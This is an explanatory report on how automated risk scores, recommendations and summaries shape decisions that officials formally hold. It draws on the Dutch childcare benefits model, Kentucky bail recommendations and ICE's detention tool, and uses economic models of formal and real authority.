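# How automated scores and forecasts steer decisions when humans formally hold authority

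## What does it mean for a score to steer a decision that a person makes?

Algorithmic decision support is software that informs a decision which a person has the right to make. That person, here called the official, may be a judge, a caseworker, a claims reviewer or a military commander. Lenders use such software to predict default, mental health services to predict self-harm, and courts to predict rearrest. Albright (2025) notes in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that loan officers, therapists and judges still normally make the final decision. An official can weigh the software's output alongside other evidence, ignore it, or sign whatever it proposes. The signature on the file looks the same each time, so it is poor evidence of what determined the result.

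In a hypothetical case, a man who can no longer dress himself applies to his city for paid home care. A program places his application in the routine queue and gives him a score of 34, meaning a 34% chance that he will enter a nursing home within a year. The city offers daily help only for scores of 40 or more, so the program proposes three visits a week. A language model condenses sixty pages of medical notes into half a page and leaves out a fall he had in March. A counter on the caseworker's screen shows how many files she still has to close before her shift ends. She reads the half page, finds the proposal sensible and signs. Only she could grant or refuse the care, but software had shaped the case at five points before she signed.

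The 34 is a risk score, a number or category that ranks a case by the predicted chance of some outcome. A forecast predicts a quantity, a date or an event, such as how many months the man will need help. The three visits are a recommendation, an action the system proposes by applying a rule to a prediction. The rule here uses a threshold, the value (40) at which the treatment of a case changes. The half page is a generated summary, text that a language model writes to be read in place of a longer record. If the caseworker had granted daily visits anyway, that would have been an override.

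Albright argues that predictions and recommendations should be kept distinct, though people often call both "algorithms". A recommendation adds a normative step, from how likely something is to what someone should do about it, so the same prediction can support many recommendations. A richer city might set its threshold at 30, for example, and would then recommend daily visits for the same man with the same score of 34.

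Software can also enter a decision at other stages. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) sorted automation into four classes of function: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. The home-care software does all but the last, which requires a person's signature. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, gives a comparable list for language models in management, where they sort incoming cases, propose options, summarise long material and let managers test an idea against objections. Park adds that such a model supplies a plausible rationale along with the proposed action, and that a busy manager who accepts both has begun to delegate judgement.

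Someone has to choose what a score will predict before it can steer a decision. Ji (2026) observes in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that need becomes a predicted cost and merit becomes a score before anyone makes a final decision. In the invented case, the chance of entering a nursing home is used as the measure of need. A man whose daughter would never let him go into a home will score low even if he badly needs help.

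Albright arranges the possible set-ups on a scale of four steps, from least to most reliant on the algorithm:

1. The official receives no algorithmic information.
2. The official receives a prediction, with no advice on what to do about it.
3. The official receives a prediction and a recommendation.
4. A rule based on the algorithm dictates the outcome.

Software has an advisory role when it supplies predictions or recommendations that an official may reject, and a decisional role when its output settles the case. Much of the research in which algorithms outperform people compares humans deciding alone with an algorithm deciding alone. As Albright points out, policymakers often do not face that choice, because humans usually make the final decision.

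The scale ranks systems by their design, but people can use them differently in practice. If officials sign every recommendation they receive, an advisory system is in effect decisional. The scale also has no step for queues or summaries, which contain neither a prediction nor a proposed action but can still determine what the official knows. Another common set of terms describes the human's position. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves each decision, from one on the loop, who monitors and steps in on exceptions, and one over the loop, who sets objectives and reviews aggregate results. Approving each decision is the strongest form of control on paper, but the same work warns that it turns into rubber-stamping when volume is high.

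### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) defined formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. Their examples come from companies and governments and don't involve software. Shareholders have limited control over their board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often approve whatever the divisions propose. A superior can always overrule a subordinate, but she will hold back if he is much better informed and wants roughly what she wants.

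Their model has a principal, who holds the right to decide, and an agent, who looks for a project to propose. The projects all look alike until someone investigates, and some would do serious damage, so neither wants to choose without information. The principal's favourite project is worth B to her. The agent's favourite is worth αB to her on average, where α (0 < α ≤ 1) measures how well his choices suit her. The principal can put effort into investigating, which tells her everything about the projects with probability E and nothing otherwise. The agent can do the same, with probability e of learning everything.

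This leaves three possible outcomes. With probability E the principal is informed and picks her own favourite. With probability (1 − E)e she is uninformed and the agent is informed, so he proposes his favourite and she approves it. In the remaining cases neither is informed and no project goes ahead. Her expected payoff is EB + (1 − E)eαB, less the cost of her effort. The agent has no formal authority, but he has real authority in a share (1 − E)e of decisions.

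The principal in this model is right to rubber-stamp, because accepting a project worth αB on average is better for her than rejecting it or guessing. This conclusion assumes that her interests and the agent's partly coincide. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider a variant in which one of the projects under consideration would lose her money. If the agent can prove what he knows, she can refuse to approve a project until he shows that it is not the losing one, so her formal authority has some effect even when she is uninformed.

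Overload lowers E, the principal's effort per agent. She investigates until the benefit of a little more knowledge, (1 − αe)B, equals the burden of the extra effort. If she supervises m agents, that burden depends on her total effort, mE, and each further unit is harder than the one before, so she gives each agent less attention as m rises. She also checks less when proposals come more reliably (higher e) or suit her better (higher α), because the benefit of investigating shrinks. Urgency reduces checking too. In a version of the model where she can investigate only after the proposal arrives, a shorter horizon makes her investigation more cursory, and if α is high enough she approves without looking.

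This example adapts the model to a review desk and is not from the 1997 paper. Suppose a full check of one file takes 20 minutes, so a reviewer can check 24 files in eight hours. If 40 files arrive each day, she can be informed about at most 24 of them, so E is at most 0.6. If 240 arrive, E is at most 0.1. Suppose also that the software attaches a proposal to every file and that she signs the files she can't check. Then e is 1, because there is always a proposal to sign, whether or not it is right.

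| Files per day | Files she can check | Highest possible E | Share signed unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 24 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 240 | 24 | 0.1 | 90% |

The machine's share of real authority rises from 40% to 90%, although the reviewer's powers and job description have not changed. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls this kind of arrangement "fictional human oversight", in which the reviewer lacks the practical capacity for independent judgement. The model simplifies real work by assuming that a person learns everything or nothing, which leaves out skimming. The reviewer with 240 files could spend two minutes on each instead of twenty minutes on a tenth of them, and might catch the gross errors that way.

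Two features of Aghion and Tirole's model do not carry over to software. In the model, overloading a superior has a benefit, because a subordinate who expects to be left alone searches harder for good projects. The best-run firm therefore always overloads its managers somewhat. A scoring program does not work harder when nobody checks it, so this benefit does not offset the loss of control. Software also has no career or private perks to pursue. The gap that α measures comes from the people who chose the software's target and trained it, and they may work outside the organisation. Park uses the term "stacked delegation" for an arrangement in which the organisation hands judgement to a system whose limits a vendor has set, and can rewrite the prompts but not retrain the model. On that account, some of the real authority that an official loses goes to the vendor.

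Having enough time does not guarantee that a person will check either. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts the 1997 model to a human worker and an AI that serves the same organisation. The better the AI, the less effort the human puts into finding out for himself, even when he holds the final say. In the simplest version, suppose the AI's preferred project is worth 80% as much to the human as his own favourite. If the AI finds its project half the time, the human informs himself with probability 0.6. If it succeeds nine times in ten, that probability falls to 0.28. The organisation may then do better with a less reliable AI, or with none, because a good but imperfect AI makes the human less attentive in the cases where it fails. These results come from a model of incentives, and the paper has no data on how far real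 workers behave this way.

### Influence

A score can control a decision without changing its outcome. At the desk with 240 files, the reviewer signs 216 unchecked, so the software controls those decisions. If a full check would have led her to the proposed result in 95% of them, that control changes about 11 outcomes a day. At the desk with 40 files, it changes fewer than one.

In this report, influence is the difference between what officials decide with an output and what they would have decided without it. Nobody can observe both decisions for the same case, so researchers compare cases, either by assigning the output at random or by finding a moment when it changed for some cases and not for others. Albright used such a moment in Kentucky, where risk predictions already existed when a June 2011 policy added a recommendation for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants only. Researchers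 need to specify what "without it" means, because adding a recommendation to a score judges already have can change their decisions by a different amount than giving both to judges who had neither.

The rate at which officials agree with a score is a poor measure of how much it steers their decisions. An official may agree with the software in 95% of cases having reached every one of those decisions independently, or in only 60% after moving a long way towards it. Overall totals can also mislead. If an output turns ten refusals into grants and ten grants into refusals among a hundred cases, the grant rate doesn't change, even though twenty people have received a different answer.

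Decision-makers' own accounts do little to settle whether a score steered them. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study with trainee general practitioners in Germany, most participants held that physicians remained responsible for clinical decisions. One said of an AI answer, "I just need to have seen it, but I make the decision." Three acknowledged a case in which an output had come close to influencing them strongly. The same doctor could truthfully say both, because having formal authority over a decision does not rule out being influenced by an output.

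### Automation bias and its opposite

Influence can improve a decision or make it worse. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated cue instead of checking the evidence. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring advice, reproduces the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, which divides the resulting errors into two types. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the system failed to flag it, and a commission error when they follow a directive that they should not have followed. The caseworker who overlooks the fall in March because no alert mentioned it makes an omission error. If she had read about the fall in the notes and approved three visits anyway because the program proposed three, she would have made a commission error.

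*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on work with Kathleen Mosier, describes an experiment in which 80 undergraduates flew simulated flights, tracking a target, watching gauges and reporting waypoints. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and gave directives. The experimenters warned them that the aid could fail but the gauges never did. The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events, and participants who had it missed an average of 2.44 of these, against 0.18 for those without it. For six other events, the aid gave a directive that the instruments contradicted, and participants followed an average of 3.92 of these directives. The group with the aid still did better overall, because correct prompts helped more often than missing or wrong ones hurt. It averaged 88.67 correct responses out of 100, against 83.68 for the group without the aid, a benefit that counting only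 the induced errors would have missed.

Wrong advice can also mislead professionals with years of training. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers had simulated the product and made 12 of the last 40 suggestions wrong, so these figures don't measure performance in any clinic.

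All of this differs from the rubber-stamping in Aghion and Tirole's model. Their principal approves because she lacks information and getting it would take more effort than she can spare, whereas Skitka's students had the correct reading on the same screen. More time per file would therefore help an overloaded reviewer but might do nothing for someone who does not look at the gauge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and accountability, so a rate measured in a cockpit simulator can't be assumed to hold in a benefits office.

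People also disregard algorithms that are right, which is called algorithm aversion. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), a study of how people evaluate AI suggestions, cites a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, which reported that people erroneously avoid algorithms after seeing them err. Aversion may be the more common failure in some settings. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the United States Military Academy with the general public and coded each response to algorithmic advice. Participants rejected correct advice 45.1% and 44.4% of the time in the two samples, and in both they did so significantly more often than they followed incorrect advice. The study acknowledges that its measure counts any failure to follow correct advice as aversion, even when a person just trusted her own first answer.

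Skitka's participants underestimated the aid's accuracy, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%, yet they followed roughly two-thirds of its wrong directives. These results do not fit easily with *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on human-AI collaboration that places aversion and automation bias at opposite ends of one spectrum.

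## How does a score decide which cases a person looks at?

Many agencies receive more cases than their staff can examine, so they process some without anyone reading them. Where a risk score determines which cases officials read, software scores every case and sorts them from highest to lowest. Managers work out how many cases the staff can handle, and officials receive that many from the top of the list. The lowest score among these cases is the threshold. Officials may decide the cases they receive however they like, but they never see the rest, which the agency pays, approves or closes as routine.

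Suppose 10,000 cases arrive each month and staff can examine the 300 with the highest scores. If a budget cut removes a third of the reviewers, the remaining staff can examine only 200, and the cases ranked 201 to 300 go unexamined. The threshold for review rose because there were fewer reviewers, not because anyone had found those 100 cases harmless or because the circumstances of the people involved had changed.

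With capacity back at 300, suppose that 1% of the other 9,700 cases are serious. Nobody notices those 97 cases. When an official wrongly clears a case, her name is on the file and a supervisor can reopen it, but a case that no official saw has no reviewer and no finding. The records for the 9,700 cases therefore look the same whether the software missed 97 serious cases or none.

In the same example, scoring also finds far more serious cases than random selection would with the same limited capacity. Suppose 90 of the 300 examined cases are serious, which brings the total number of serious cases to 187. If the agency picked 300 cases at random, it would find five or six serious ones on average and miss about 181.

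The officials keep formal authority over all 10,000 cases but have real authority over only 300. The overloaded reviewer with 240 files a day can still open any file before she signs it, but these officials can't open the other 9,700. Screeners at child-protection hotlines that score incoming reports, by contrast, can read each report and overrule the score.

### The Dutch childcare benefits model

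A Dutch example is unusually well documented because parliament asked the government to publish the model's details after a national scandal. From April 2013 to November 2019, the Dutch benefits agency (now Dienst Toeslagen, then part of the tax administration) ran a "risk classification model" on claims for childcare and rent benefits. According to *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, which the finance ministry sent to parliament in 2022, the software estimated the risk of an error in each of the agency's draft decisions every month, shortly before payment. Staff reviewed the drafts with the highest risk. The agency approved low-scoring childcare claims automatically, as Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes.

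Data analysts and enforcement staff chose the indicators. The algorithm then set their weights using examples of correct and incorrect claims, and adjusted the weights as new examples came in. One indicator for rent benefit was whether the rent was divisible by ten, probably because a round sum suggested that the claimant had not copied it from the contract. The rent was divisible by ten in 42% of the selected rent claims, compared with 6% of all rent claims. Other indicators described the claimant, such as income and, for a time, Dutch citizenship.

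The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter to parliament from state secretary A.C. van Huffelen, describes how the indicators interacted. Two people registered at one address could be a single parent and a child, or two adults with no children, which is less usual for someone claiming childcare benefit, so the algorithm combined the number of residents with the number of children. Because of these interactions, the ministry could not calculate how much any one indicator had added to a score. Reviewers took the highest-ranked claims as far as capacity allowed. Van Huffelen wrote that an individual's score revealed little about the chance of selection, because selection depended on how everyone else scored. The agency skipped claims with no changes, claims already under objection and claims that staff had recently checked.

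Selection affected claimants before an official decided anything. Dienst Toeslagen's *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024) reports that new claimants waited for their money until the review ended, while people who had asked for a change kept receiving the old amount. The reviewer asked for evidence, such as proof of working hours, and checked whether the claim met the legal conditions. Amnesty International, drawing on the data protection authority's investigation, reports that the reviewer received no explanation of the high score. She knew that the software had ranked the claim as risky, but not whether the rank came from an implausible number of childcare hours or from the claimant's citizenship.

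The model selected almost 93,000 claims, about 26,000 of them for childcare, and staff reduced or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of cases. That rate depends on what staff counted as an error, so it does not by itself show that the model was accurate. Until October 2019, staff applied the rules so strictly that parents could lose the whole benefit for leaving a small part of their own contribution unpaid or for missing a letter. Dienst Toeslagen later sampled 600 childcare files that the model had selected. Staff had requested evidence in 448 of them, and 221 of those parents had not replied in full. Only 71 of the 221 got a reminder, although the law required one before the agency could stop a benefit. Some parents may therefore have lost money they were entitled to. There is also no baseline of randomly chosen claims to compare with the 60% to 70%, and the Ministerie van Financiën recommended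 random samples and control groups for future models.

### What the investigations found

In July 2020, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a report on the use of nationality in childcare benefits. It found the citizenship indicator unlawful, because the agency could have managed with less intrusive data, and discriminatory, because nothing objectively justified the distinction. In its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the authority dated the violation from March 2016 to October 2018 and fined the finance minister a total of €2.75 million for this and two other uses of nationality data. The Ministerie van Financiën acknowledged that the agency's management adopted a data protection assessment of the model only in March 2021, eight months after permanently stopping the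 model.

The ministry's 2022 analysis compared childcare claimants whom the model had selected with all recipients of the benefit, using data from 2015 to 2019.

| | Selected | All recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch nationality | 79% | 96% |
| Average annual income of applicant | €14,948 | €38,485 |
| Has a partner | 23% | 86% |
| Median age of citizen service number | 2 years | 28 years |

The ministry sees an innocent explanation for part of the gap. People on low incomes receive the highest benefits, so they can also run up the largest debts if a claim is wrong. But the list was still unrepresentative after the agency stopped using citizenship as an indicator. In one month of 2019, 21% of the 1,000 highest-scoring childcare claimants still lacked Dutch nationality, against under 5% of everyone else. Other indicators can carry much of the same information. One was the age of the citizen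 service number, which was used to find out how long someone had been in the country, according to the agency's own assessment.

Dienst Toeslagen also examined whether reviewers had treated the model's selections more harshly than other claims. Staff who had never handled the model's cases compared 1,200 files that it had selected with 1,200 that had reached reviewers by other routes. For childcare benefit, the other route was a simple rule that sent large claims to review. The staff found no sign of harsher treatment, and reviewers had telephoned claimants or third parties more often in the model's cases (140 files against 83). However, reviewers had also more often added a marker that sent all of a claimant's later claims to manual review (233 of the 600 childcare files from the model, against 186 of the 600 others). The rent comparison was unsuitable because many of those claimants had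 just been checked.

This suggests that the score had most of its influence before a reviewer opened the file. Two parents could make the same small mistake, and one would lose the whole benefit while the other heard nothing, because they were ranked differently on a list. The study is weaker evidence that the reviews were fair, because it only compared claims that the agency considered risky with each other and deliberately did not reassess any decision.

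A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the treatment of parents in the wider affair was an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the next month. A second parliamentary inquiry, in 2024, found that the model lacked statistically relevant indicators and did not correct for bias, and that the agency had confused claims likely to contain mistakes with claims likely to be fraudulent.

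According to the Ministerie van Financiën, staff decided every claim that the model selected, and the model counted Dutch citizens with a second nationality as Dutch. Of the more than 80,000 people the model selected, the government's recovery organisation has recognised about 5,500 as victims, whereas 19,000 parents had already received compensation by mid-2021. The official record therefore does not support the account, often repeated, that software accused the parents. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, for example, wrote in a 2026 opinion piece that a self-learning system had wrongly accused about 35,000 families of fraud, and that dual nationality was one of its risk factors.

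Many of the others probably came to the agency's attention in different ways. In its group-fraud investigations, staff usually selected parents for using a particular childcare provider, and the 2021 letter to parliament stated that the model played no part. The 2022 analysis found, however, that a screening team involved in starting such investigations had also received the scores. The number of victims is also in dispute. NL Times' *20000 parents wrongly compensated victims benefits scandal sources say* (2026) reported that the newspaper NRC had concluded that about 20,000 parents were wrongly compensated. The ministry replied that it could not judge this without reassessing every file.

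### Selection without a score

People who choose cases by hand can discriminate too. Amnesty International reports that after a fraud alert concerning 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, Dutch officials investigated all 6,047 applicants of that nationality. The officials found them by searching a database, without any risk score. Staff also kept a watch list, and anyone on it had every claim reviewed by hand for a long time. The ministry later could not establish why staff had listed some suspects and not others. Reviewers could also see a claimant's second nationality on their screens, although the government told the Dutch lower house that they had not used it to select cases.

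With a model, an investigator can at least examine the indicators and rankings afterwards, if the agency keeps them. The comparison in the table above was possible because the agency had stored each claim's indicator values. It starts in 2015 because the ministry could not recover the values for 2014.

Replacing people with a score does little to reduce discrimination if the score copies their choices. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) describes a British medical school that built a program in the 1980s to sort its applications and trained it on earlier admission decisions. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, as the human selectors apparently had.

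The choice of what to predict can have a similar effect. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives another example, from Barocas and Selbst, in which an employer defines a good worker as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live further from work, that definition puts them at a disadvantage even if they do the job better.

A hospital that wants to offer extra care to its sickest patients could make the same kind of mistake by ranking patients by expected cost. Those who had received less treatment than others with the same illness would have smaller past bills, and so lower scores. Similarly, a tax office that ranks returns by the chance of any error may fill its list with small mistakes by people on low incomes, while ranking by the amount of missing tax would favour larger sums.

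The Dutch agency wanted to predict errors, but its examples of errors came from reviewers applying very strict rules. In effect, the model learned to predict which claims those reviewers would correct.

### Selection feedback

An agency usually learns whether a case was serious only by examining it. If the next version of a model trains on examined cases, its examples come from the cases the last version sent people to examine. This is called selection feedback, and the Dutch model had a form of it from the start. In 2013 its builders trained it on checked cases from the forerunner of a fraud blacklist. The EDPB's *Tax Administration fined for fraud 'black list'* reports that the tax administration was later fined separately over that blacklist because it had no statutory basis for processing the personal data on it. While the model was running, the agency also trained it on review results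 for people on the watch list. An employee could therefore send a parent to a strict review without explaining why, and any fault the reviewer found became one of the model's examples of an incorrect claim.

Zuiderveen Borgesius describes the same problem in policing, where extra attention to one neighbourhood produces more recorded crime there even if its crime level is average. Suppose people in two districts, North and South, commit offences at the same rate, and every patrol records one offence a day. If the police, for historical reasons, send 60 patrols to North and 40 to South, they record 60 offences a day in North and 40 in South. A model trained on those records ranks North as riskier.

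If the police allocate patrols in proportion to recorded offences, they will send 60 and 40 again, and the mistake will never correct itself. If they send 80 patrols to North, the top-ranked district, the next day's records will show 80 offences there against 20 in the other district, and North will appear four times as dangerous. The amount of crime will not have changed in either district, whereas a self-fulfilling forecast causes what it predicts. An analyst could spot the mistake by dividing recorded offences by patrols, but only because every patrol in this example records the same number of offences.

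Random checks can correct the feedback if the police use them properly. Suppose they set aside ten of 100 patrols and send five to each district, whatever the model predicts. Those patrols record five offences in each district, showing that the rates are equal. The other 90, split in the same four-to-one ratio, record 72 in North and 18 in South. If the police pool all the records, the totals are 77 and 23, and a model trained on them will still rank North far ahead. The police need to analyse the random checks separately, or weight each record to account for how likely a patrol was to be there.

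Random checks also take a long time to find anything rare. The agency with 10,000 cases a month could spend 30 of its 300 reviews on random cases from below the threshold. If 1% of those are serious, it will find one roughly every three months. To estimate that 1% to within about 0.6 percentage points either way, it would need around 1,000 checks, which would take almost three years. It would also have to skip 30 cases a month just above the threshold. If one in five of those is serious, it would miss six serious cases a month that it would otherwise have found.

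Random checks also don't help when the examination itself is biased. If patrols in North record street drinking and patrols in South ignore it, their records will differ in the same way even when their routes are chosen at random. Dutch reviewers checking a random sample in 2015 could still have rejected a whole claim over a small unpaid contribution, and the model would have learned to give the highest rank to the parents most likely to make that mistake.

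## Is it the prediction or the recommendation that moves officials?

Agencies often introduce risk scores together with advice on how to act on them. If decisions then change, nobody can tell whether officials learned something from the prediction or followed the advice. In Kentucky, judges had access to predictions before the state added recommendations, so Albright could study their effects separately.

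When a judge sets money bail, a defendant who can't pay stays in jail, although no court has convicted him. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, describes the case of Keith White, who spent 83 days in jail before his trial because he could not pay the $7,500 bail a Kentucky judge set in 2018. Albright calls a bail decision lenient if the judge requires no money.

### How Kentucky scored defendants

Within 24 hours of a defendant arriving at the jail, a pretrial officer interviewed him, calculated his risk score and phoned a judge. The judge heard about the defendant and the alleged incident, and decided in a few minutes. The score predicted whether the defendant would miss court or be rearrested before trial. It was based on 12 yes-or-no questions and ranged from 0 to 24 points.

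| Points | Risk level | Recommendation from June 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Low | No money bail |
| 6–13 | Moderate | No money bail |
| 14–24 | High | None |

A man would get 7 points for having another case pending, and 2 each for earlier misdemeanour convictions, a history of drug abuse and no verified local address. His total of 13 would make him a moderate risk. If he also couldn't show any means of support, he would get one more point and become a high risk. The officer told the judge only the level, so the judge could not distinguish a 13 from a 6, or a 14 from a 24.

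The law that introduced the recommendations took effect on 8 June 2011. It also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk".

Legislators wanted far more leniency than judges had been showing. About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had granted lenient bail in only 32%. Albright calculates that to match existing practice, the legislature would have recommended lenient bail for scores below 4, not below 14.

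### Measuring the effect of the recommendation

Albright examined about 131,000 initial bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013, a period in which the scoring formula stayed the same. She left out offences for which police were supposed to issue a citation instead of making an arrest under the new law, because the mix of those cases could have changed.

She first compared decisions over time. Low-risk and moderate-risk cases gained a recommendation in June 2011, while high-risk cases did not. If something else had made judges more lenient that summer, such as overcrowded jails, high-risk defendants should have benefited too. She therefore subtracted the change among high-risk cases from the change among the rest:

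effect = (after − before, low and moderate risk) − (after − before, high risk)

Lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points from a starting rate of 31%. The two groups had followed similar trends before the law, but Albright could observe those trends for less than three months because the formula had changed in March.

She also compared defendants just below the threshold score of 14 with those just above it. After the law, defendants just below were 12.7 percentage points more likely to receive lenient bail. The recommendation can't account for that whole gap, because the label also changes from moderate to high at the threshold, and defendants just above it were more likely to have a felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting the old gap from the new one leaves 6.2 percentage points, a relative increase of about 40%,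 since 16% of defendants with a score of 14 received lenient bail.

These estimates could still be too high. Before the law, some judges decided without hearing the risk level. For them, the law added a prediction as well as a recommendation, so some of the rise could have come from the prediction.

Court records don't show what judges and officers discussed, so Albright estimated how often judges had used the risk levels before the law. She looked at the threshold between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation stays the same. After the law, defendants just below the threshold were 9.9 percentage points more likely to receive lenient bail than those just above it. Before the law, the gap was 7.9 points. If all judges respond to the levels the same way once they hear them, judges had already been using them in 7.9/9.9 of cases, or about 80%.

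The remaining 20% determine the size of the correction. If L is the effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high", the recommendation's own effect is 6.2 − 0.2L points. L can be at most 8.1 points, because 80% of it cannot exceed the 6.5-point gap that existed before the law. The recommendation therefore added between 4.6 and 6.2 points, a relative increase of 30% to 40% for these marginal cases. This range does not include the statistical uncertainty in each input, and the figures from before the law are noisy.

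Albright's other check avoids the calculation by using misdemeanour cases with a score of 0. These defendants had no risk factors, so judges had little need for software to recognise that the risk was low. Lenient bail still rose by 14 to 15 points.

| Cases | Baseline rate of lenient bail | Increase in percentage points | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All low and moderate risk, uncorrected | 31% | about 15 | about 50% |
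| Close to the threshold of 14, corrected | 16% | 4.6 to 6.2 | 30% to 40% |
| Misdemeanours with a score of 0 | 66% | 14 to 15 | 22% |

The recommendation therefore had an effect of its own, but the labels also influenced judges. At the threshold between 5 and 6 points, judges treated defendants differently even though their predicted risk was nearly the same and their recommendation was identical. Where designers divide a scale into levels can affect decisions even if they recommend nothing.

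These effects may be larger or smaller in other courts. Kentucky judges set bail by phone, without the defendant present and before any prosecutor had reviewed the case, while judges in many other places hold a hearing.

### New information or less blame?

Albright tests two explanations. Judges might have learned something about the defendant's risk from the recommendation, or the recommendation might have reduced the blame they expected if a lenient decision went wrong.

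Her model assumes that a judge cares about her reputation. If she releases someone without money bail and he commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake. If she jails someone who would have returned to court, nobody can, because he never gets the chance to show it. Four quantities determine her choice:

- p is the chance that the defendant will miss court or be rearrested if she asks for no money.
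- M is the cost to her if that happens.
- q is the chance that he will stay in jail if she sets money bail.
- D is the cost to her of keeping him there.

The judge sets money bail when pM is greater than qD. Suppose q is 0.5, D is 2 and M is 10. The expected downside of money bail, qD, is then 1, so she sets it when p is above 10%. If a recommendation lets her share the blame and M falls to 5, she sets it only when p is above 20%. A defendant with a 15% risk is now released without money bail, although her estimate of his risk has not changed.

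If recommendations only convey information, they can affect only p. A judge who already knows a defendant's risk level learns nothing from a recommendation based on that level, so her decisions should stay the same. If recommendations reduce blame, judges should set lenient bail more often for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants and as often as before for high-risk ones. Albright's results fit the blame explanation. The cases with a score of 0 are especially hard to explain by new information.

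Her direct evidence about blame is anecdotal. Judges in New York City said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. After a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime, a district attorney in Milwaukee faced calls for his removal, partly because the bail did not match the risk assessment. These stories show that recommendations can protect officials from blame and that departing from them can expose officials to it, but not how many Kentucky judges were thinking about blame.

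The test also gives stronger evidence against new information as the cause than it gives for blame. Judges may have felt bound to respect a recommendation written into law, or agreed with it because they had to give a reason for overriding it. Either would produce the same pattern, with a rise for low and moderate risk and none for high risk. Comparing judges who faced close elections with judges whose posts were secure could help separate these explanations.

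Older sentencing guidelines had similar effects without elaborate software. Albright cites a 2012 study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl, who looked at cases where someone had miscalculated the recommended sentence. Mistakenly high or low recommendations changed the sentences judges imposed. This confirms that recommendations influence judges, but it doesn't show why, since a judge who missed the error could have taken the figure as information about the case.

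### A recommendation that disappeared

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) made the opposite change from Kentucky. Its officers decide whether to detain or release noncitizens and, like bail judges, consider danger and flight risk. In 2012, the Department of Homeland Security adopted a scoring tool called the Risk Classification Assessment. The department intended it to curb detention, according to *Punishing with Impunity* (Koulish and Evans, 2022).

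Until 2017, the tool could recommend release, detention or referral to a supervisor. On 5 June 2017, ICE removed release from the list and cut referrals by two-thirds, after which the tool recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten. The department said it wanted to align the agency's processes with President Trump's executive order calling for an end to "catch and release", according to ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*. The option to recommend release on bond had already been removed, according to *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention*, so detention without bond was now the only substantive recommendation left.

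In *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, Hausman (2025) compared decisions shortly before and after ICE changed its risk assessment software. Releases, including those on bond, fell from around 10% to around 5% of decisions. The executive order came before the software change, so it alone would not explain a sudden drop on the day of the change.

This is weaker evidence than Kentucky's about the effect of recommendations alone, because ICE changed the flight-risk scores at the same time. Hausman could not measure how much of the fall came from each change. Unlike judges, who are independent, ICE officers also answer to supervisors. After June 2017, supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who chose release. Officers may have followed the tool because they took its recommendations as instructions from their managers.

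Officers had never treated the tool's recommendations equally. Hausman compares their overrides with those of judges in two other studies:

| Officials | Overrode the lenient recommendation | Overrode the harsh recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| ICE officers, before June 2017 | Well over half the time | Almost never |
| Judges in a study of criminal bail | 12% | Over half the time |
| Judges studied by Stevenson and Doleac | 57% | 27% |

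A recommendation that officials usually reject can still account for most of the cases in which they take the action it proposes. This is how removing the recommendation to release could halve releases even though officers had usually rejected it. Suppose the tool recommends release for 20 people and officers override it for 12 of them, so eight go free. If the tool then recommends detention for all 20, and officers almost never override detention, hardly any of those eight will go free.

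Overrides can also vary with the defendant's race. Hausman notes research finding that officials often set high bail even when an algorithm predicts little risk, particularly if the defendant is Black. A lenient recommendation can then help white defendants more, even if the tool gives both groups identical scores. Neither his study nor Albright's measures this difference, because his ICE data contain no demographic information and Albright uses race only as a control.

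### When officials change the tool

ICE officers' objections also led the agency to change the tool. In *The Human Factor*, Koulish and Calvo (2019) analysed 1.4 million cases from 2012 to 2016, when ICE used 19 versions of the tool. Officers could object in writing to a recommendation, and supervisors could overrule it. Under a version used around the 2012 election, officers objected in 32.6% of cases classified as a low security risk and 17.8% of those classified as high. Under a version from 2015 and 2016, the rates were 20.3% and 1.7%. Officers objected less overall, but their remaining objections were overwhelmingly to lenient recommendations.

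In January 2014, ICE headquarters told its field offices that it was changing the algorithm to match their actual decisions more closely, so that supervisors would have to override it less often. The new version gave more weight to criminal records, so fewer people received a low security score. Koulish and Calvo conclude that officers had in effect reverse-engineered the tool through their objections.

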